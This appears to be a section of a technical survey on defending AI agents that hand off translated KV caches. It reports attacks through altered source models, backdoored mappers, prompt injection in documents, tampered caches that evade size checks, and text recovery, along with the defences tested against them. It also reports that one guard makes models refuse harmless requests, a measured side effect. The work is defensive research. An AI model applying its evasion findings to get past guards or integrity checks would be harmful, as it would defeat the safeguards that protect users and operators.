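Kvedaras and Rasymas likewise found that performance collapses under repeated translation. When they translated each segment only once, as KV-Lingo does, the target model did as well as if it had reread the text. The losses Baser and colleagues measured therefore apply to systems that remap the whole cache at every switch, and a system can avoid them by keeping each segment's original cache.

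## Defences for mapped caches, 2026

Keeping the original cache of each segment prevents the damage from repeated mapping, but it doesn't make a single handoff safer. The defences that researchers tested in 2026 protect the target's behaviour, the integrity of the cache or the privacy of the text. Only those that protect behaviour have been tested on mapped caches. Researchers built the others for agents that share one model, so how they would work with a mapper must largely be inferred.

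### Refusals in the calibration data

The simplest behavioural defence changes only the calibration data. Baser and colleagues refitted the ridge mapper from Qwen3 14B to 32B on 300 or 500 sequences of web text plus 500 conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The source was a copy of the 14B model altered so that it no longer refuses. The 32B model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of 283 harmful requests with the original mapper, about 32% with the refitted one, and 20.5% when it processed the requests itself. The refusal conversations therefore removed about 60% of the increase in harmful answers caused by the altered source.

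The defence made the model only slightly worse at predicting new web text, raising its perplexity from 8.36 to at most 8.48. But the test requests came from the same two collections as the refusal conversations, so the defence might be less effective against other kinds of request.

Baser and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 points to the source's decision to comply, which is already in the cache that the mapper converts. An invented example shows how this could make the repair partial. Suppose a target coordinate should be 3 for harmful requests and 0 for all others. The source has one feature for a harmful topic and one for its own decision to refuse, and in the unaltered source both are 1 on harmful requests and 0 elsewhere. The calibration data can't separate the two features, so ridge gives each a weight of about 1.5. In an altered source, the topic feature is still 1 on harmful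 requests but the refusal feature is 0, so the target receives about 1.5 instead of 3. Adding more refusals to the calibration data would not change how the weight is split between the two features.

### VReparo

VReparo corrects the cache after mapping, without changing the mapper. Lin, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *To Cache or Not to Cache* (October 2026) for variants of one base model that reuse each other's caches directly. According to Baser and colleagues, the paper measures how such reuse shifts a model's safety without an attack, but tests neither attackers nor mappers between models of different sizes or families.

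VReparo corrects reused value vectors and leaves the keys unchanged. For each attention head in each layer, it replaces a value vector v with Av + c, where A and c are fitted to bring the result close to the value the target would compute itself. A penalty keeps A near the identity matrix. A strength setting determines how much of the correction to apply, and the rule for choosing it limits how often the target may refuse prompts from XSTest, a collection that includes safe requests resembling harmful ones.

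VReparo needs only a cache in the target's format, so Baser and colleagues could apply it after all their mappers, using its developers' code. It removed much of the harm that a handoff adds when the source is unaltered. With the ridge mapper for Qwen, it lowered the success rate of a role-play template from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native rate of 26.4%.

The correction did much worse against an altered source. On Qwen, the target still gave harmful answers to between 26.7% and 56.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with a native rate of 18.8%. On Llama, it did so for as many as 58.8%, compared with a native rate of 30.0%. Attackers who took the correction into account when optimising their text succeeded on 36% of requests on Qwen and 31% to 54% on Llama. When the target read the same text directly, the attacks succeeded on only 5% of requests on Qwen and 7% to 18% on Llama.

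VReparo's selection rule also led it to apply no correction to six of eight backdoored Llama mappers. This may be because a backdoored mapper can look safe on prompts without the trigger. On Llama, the correction also sometimes severely reduced capability. With SwaT fitted on web text, GSM8K accuracy fell from 42.8% to 5.6%.

### HandoffGuard

Refusal calibration and VReparo both learn from an honest source's caches. Baser and colleagues designed HandoffGuard to learn from an attacker's caches as well. Balogh and Jelasity's adversarially fitted stitches similarly learned from altered images.

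The guard is a small network for each layer of the target. It takes the key and value vectors of a mapped token from all heads together, before the target's position encoding, and adds a correction:

[k; v] + r · U g(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖]).

The matrix D compresses the rescaled keys and values to 64 numbers, and g is a smooth relative of ReLU. U then expands the 64 numbers back to full size, which is 2,048 numbers per layer and token in Qwen3 32B. The factor r is the typical size of the token's entries, so the correction scales with them. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. For Ministral 3 14B, the guard has about 10 million weights, compared with about a billion in the mapper.

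Training aims to make the target give the reply it would have given natively. Let C be the target's own cache for a request, Ĉ the mapped cache, G the guard and y* the target's native reply. The guard minimises the average of

Σₜ KL( p(· | C, y*₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | G(Ĉ), y*₍<t₎) ),

where y*₍<t₎ is the reply before token t and the sum covers the first 32 tokens. As in KV-Lingo's objective, KL measures how much the two predictions differ.

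For example, suppose the target natively begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, and the mapped cache changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the guard brings the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01. A guard that made the target refuse everything would score badly, because the target natively answers harmless requests.

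Baser and colleagues trained two variants of the guard on 400 harmful, 400 harmless and 200 borderline requests, using only the ridge mapper fitted on web text. The standard guard was trained on caches from the unaltered source and from an altered one. The stronger guard was also trained on inputs perturbed inside the source to push the target towards complying. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that the target answered harmfully when an altered source processed them.

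| Source to target | Target alone | No guard | Standard guard | Stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 25.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 18.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 30.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 |

The standard guard came within 4.5 points of the native rate on all three pairs. On StrongREJECT, whose requests are more direct, it cut the rate from 17–47% to 2–6%. However, Baser and colleagues tested each guard only on the altered model used to train it, and they make no claim about other altered models.

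The standard guard imitates native replies, including harmful ones. With an unaltered source and the ridge mapper for Llama, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 14.2% to 19.6%, closer to the native rate of 30.0%.

The standard guard preserved capability well. Compared with the same mapper without the guard, MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose by 1.6 to 10 points. But the guard doesn't recover all the accuracy lost to the mapper. On Qwen, MMLU accuracy was 72.8% with the guard and 79.2% under native inference.

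The stronger guard makes the target refuse too many harmless requests. On Llama, the target refused 14.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, twice the native rate, and 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. For this reason, Baser and colleagues recommend the standard guard as the default.

Protection carried over only partly to other attacks and mappers. The standard guard brought the role-play template on Qwen back to its native success rate, but on Llama the guards made a different template succeed 45% to 62% of the time, compared with 29.6% natively. The stronger guard, trained for the ridge mapper, cut harmful answers on Llama from 46.2% to 16.2% when used with CacheBridge without retraining. On Qwen it cut them only from 55.0% to 33.8%, and retraining it for CacheBridge lowered them to 19.6%. An operator who changes mappers should therefore expect to retrain the guard.

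An attacker who knows the guard's weights can still get harmful answers to 73% to 88% of requests, so the operator has to keep those weights secret.

HandoffGuard also reduced prompt injection, but by making the target refuse. Baser and colleagues put the Llama guards in front of Meta-SecAlign-8B, the model trained to ignore instructions in documents. With the ridge mapper and no guard, the model carried out 29.6% of the planted instructions in AlpacaFarm. The standard guard lowered this to 10.0% but raised refusals of inputs with injections from 7.4% to 24.2%. The stronger guard stopped every injection, but the target refused 94% of inputs with injections and 18% of those without.

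The original defence let the model ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. A refusal blocks the instruction but leaves the task undone, so someone who can plant text in a web page could still stop an assistant from working with that page. Baser and colleagues suspect that the guard treats the planted phrase, which mentions hacking, as a harmful request. If so, the guard might offer less protection against innocent-sounding instructions.

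### Keyed manifests

A behavioural guard accepts any cache it receives and tries to correct the cache's effects, whereas an integrity defence checks whether the cache is the one the sender produced.

Brito and Baquero first tried to detect tampered caches from their contents. Rejecting caches with unusually large entries stopped crude attacks, but attackers got through by keeping entries at a normal size. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require evidence from several documents, the check rejected none of the malicious caches, and exact accuracy fell from 47% to 16%. A trained detector did no better than discarding caches at random.

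The next defence is cryptographic. The sender writes a manifest, a short record of who produced the cache, for which session and with which model. It also includes a fingerprint of the sender's visible statement, the shape of the cache and a fingerprint of all the cache's numbers. The sender uses the manifest and a secret key to compute a code called an HMAC. The receiver recomputes the fingerprints, uses the same key to recompute the code, and rejects the cache if anything differs. An attacker can't produce a valid code for a changed cache without the key.

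This check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 tampered ones. After rejecting a cache, the system still has to answer without its evidence. Dropping the rejected cache gave 45% accuracy on the HotPotQA questions, and replacing it with the sender's visible statement gave 46%, so most of the loss disappeared.

A mapper invalidates the fingerprint because it changes every number in the cache. The receiver would therefore have to check the source's cache before mapping it, then run the mapper on a trusted machine. If another party runs the mapper, that party would need its own key and manifest. The mapper's weights need similar protection, since a manifest for the cache doesn't reveal a backdoor in the mapper.

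### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the evidence of origin into the keys and values themselves. The sender uses a secret key to choose some coordinates and a pattern of plus and minus signs over the token positions, then shifts each chosen coordinate slightly up or down. If xₜ is the original number at position t, σₜ the sign (+1 or −1) and α the size of the shift, the new number is xₜ + ασₜ. The detector multiplies each number by its sign and averages over the n positions:

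(1/n) Σ σₜ(xₜ + ασₜ) = (1/n) Σ σₜxₜ + α,

because σₜ² = 1. If the signs are unrelated to the original numbers, the first term is close to zero and the score is close to α. In an unmarked cache it is close to zero.

For example, four positions might hold the numbers 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, with the signs +, −, − and +. With α = 0.1, the marked numbers are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Their plain average is still 0.3, so an observer who looks only at averages sees no change, while the detector's average is 0.1. KVMARK also varies the pattern between heads and ties the key to the input, so that an attacker can't reuse a marked cache from an earlier query.

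In a team of four agents, the detector recognised the watermark in all 1,500 handoffs, with no false positives. It also detected Wang and colleagues' steering attack and rejected 499 of 500 reused caches. When attackers altered 17 of the model's 36 layers, it identified exactly those 17. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference.

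Beheshti and Xu present the watermark as an answer to a weakness of manifests, which is that a compromised sender can sign a malicious cache. But in KVMARK each agent holds its own key, so an attacker who takes over an agent could also mark a corrupted cache correctly. A sender without the key can produce neither a valid watermark nor a valid manifest. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that they address this weakness only partly. Their remedy relies on the agents adding to the same cache as it moves along, so that a monitor can still check earlier agents' watermarks at later stages. It succeeded in all 500 tests over three handoffs.

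That remedy assumes that all the agents have the same architecture. A ridge mapper would mix the marked coordinates with thousands of others, so the original detector could no longer locate the watermark. The watermark could be checked before mapping, as with a manifest, but a model further along the chain could then no longer check it directly.

### When the authentic source is unsafe

Neither method protects against a source that is authentic but unsafe. Suppose a developer downloads an altered copy of Qwen3 14B, believing it is the original, and gives it a key. Its caches will carry valid manifests and watermarks because they are exactly what that model computed, and the model name in a manifest is only as reliable as the machine that wrote it.

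A developer could catch this substitution on their own machine by comparing the downloaded weights with the publisher's own fingerprint. For a source on someone else's machine, the developer would need remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of what software it is running. Brito and Baquero leave remote attestation out of their scheme.

Even perfect authentication only establishes where a cache came from, so behavioural defences are still needed to limit what the cache does. In Baser and colleagues' tests, mapping alone often made harmful answers more common, and a verified source still encodes any instruction planted in a web page.

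### Hiding private text

A manifest doesn't conceal the text in a cache. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains the sender to transform its cache before sharing it, so that the receiver can use the cache for the task but can't easily reconstruct the sender's private input.

They train the transformation against a decoder that tries to recover the private text. Let L_rec be the decoder's error and L_task the error on the shared task. The decoder learns to reduce L_rec, while the transformation learns to reduce

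L_task − βL_rec,

so it gains from making the decoder fail. The positive number β determines how much task performance the sender will give up for privacy. (The paper's combined formula has the opposite sign on the privacy term, but its account of the training matches this version.) The two sides take turns, as in the adversarial training of vec2vec. HandoffGuard borrows the idea of a learned transformation but applies it at the receiver and for a different purpose.

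Asif and colleagues tested LCGuard on Qwen3 4B, using two privacy benchmarks and two ways of organising the agents. Without protection, leakage scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and attacks succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. When LCGuard trained against a decoder that saw all the shared caches, leakage fell to 0.17–0.20 and attack success to 22–26%. Task scores fell by one to four points and helpfulness by six or seven. In one of the four settings, a competing method, ADAPT, leaked less than LCGuard (0.15 against 0.20), but it lowered the task score from 0.72 to 0.42.

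Like robust accuracy, these figures depend on the attacks tested, and a better decoder might recover more. The agents also all used the same model. If a mapper were fitted on ordinary caches, LCGuard's transformed caches would be unlike its calibration data, so LCGuard and the mapper would probably have to be fitted together.

A more basic limit on these defences follows from Baser and colleagues' finding that any useful mapped cache encodes its text. Anyone who obtains a working cache and the target model's public weights can run the model on the cache and retrieve whatever the intended user could, such as an account number.

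Exact recall depends on the tokens' identities. When Kvedaras and Rasymas supplied these identities, the target retrieved a detail from 64,000-token texts 83% to 100% of the time, although the longest training prompt was an eighth as long. A transformation that removed token identities would protect the text but prevent exact recall. LCGuard can therefore hide private details only if the receiver doesn't need them. Encryption can protect the other details in transit and storage but, as with embedding databases, the system must decrypt the cache before using it.

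### The cost compared with rereading

An operator can avoid most of these problems by sending the text instead of a mapped cache, though the target must then run a full prefill. The target's refusals and its defence against prompt injection then work as usual, and an altered source model can't influence the answer through its cache. The text can still leak or be changed on the way, but people and filters can at least inspect it.

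| Defence | Extra work at each handoff | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal calibration | None | Perplexity from 8.36 to at most 8.48 |
| VReparo | An affine correction of every value | Up to 37 points on GSM8K in one Llama setting |
| Standard HandoffGuard | 3.6% to 8.2% of the target's prefill time | At most 1.8 points on MMLU |
| Keyed manifest | Fingerprinting the whole cache, about 279 megabytes per problem | None for honest caches |
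| KVMARK | Marking and checking the cache | No significant loss of accuracy |
| LCGuard | Transforming the cache before sending it | 6 or 7 points of helpfulness |
| Rereading the text | 100% of the target's prefill time | None relative to native inference |

The guard takes little time compared with a full prefill but a lot compared with the mapping. The ridge mapper for Qwen converted a 32,768-token cache in about 4% of the time that rereading took. If the guard added 3.6% to 8.2%, the total would be about 8% to 12%, making the handoff 8 to 13 times as fast as rereading instead of 25 times. In the serving system where CacheBridge's handoff was six times as fast as rereading, the guard would reduce that to between four and five times. Kvedaras and Rasymas report that their translators shortened the wait for the first token by factors of 18.7 and 46.8 at 64,000 tokens, so a similar guard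 would probably take longer than the translation. On speed alone, a guarded handoff can still be worthwhile for long conversations.

A check that takes less compute is to run a safety filter on the text before the source reads it. Baser and colleagues point out that this filter can't verify whether the target will still refuse when given the mapped cache, so it would complement a guard and not replace it.

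As a compromise, the target could reread only part of the text, but no existing mapper can attach a mapped segment to a cache that the target already holds. Baser and colleagues expect that having the target read only the user's task would not save the injection defence. It looks more promising to have the target read the untrusted document itself and accept a mapped cache for a long, trusted history. This would still avoid much of the rereading when the document is short, but nobody has tested whether the defence works when the cache for the text before the document comes from a mapper.
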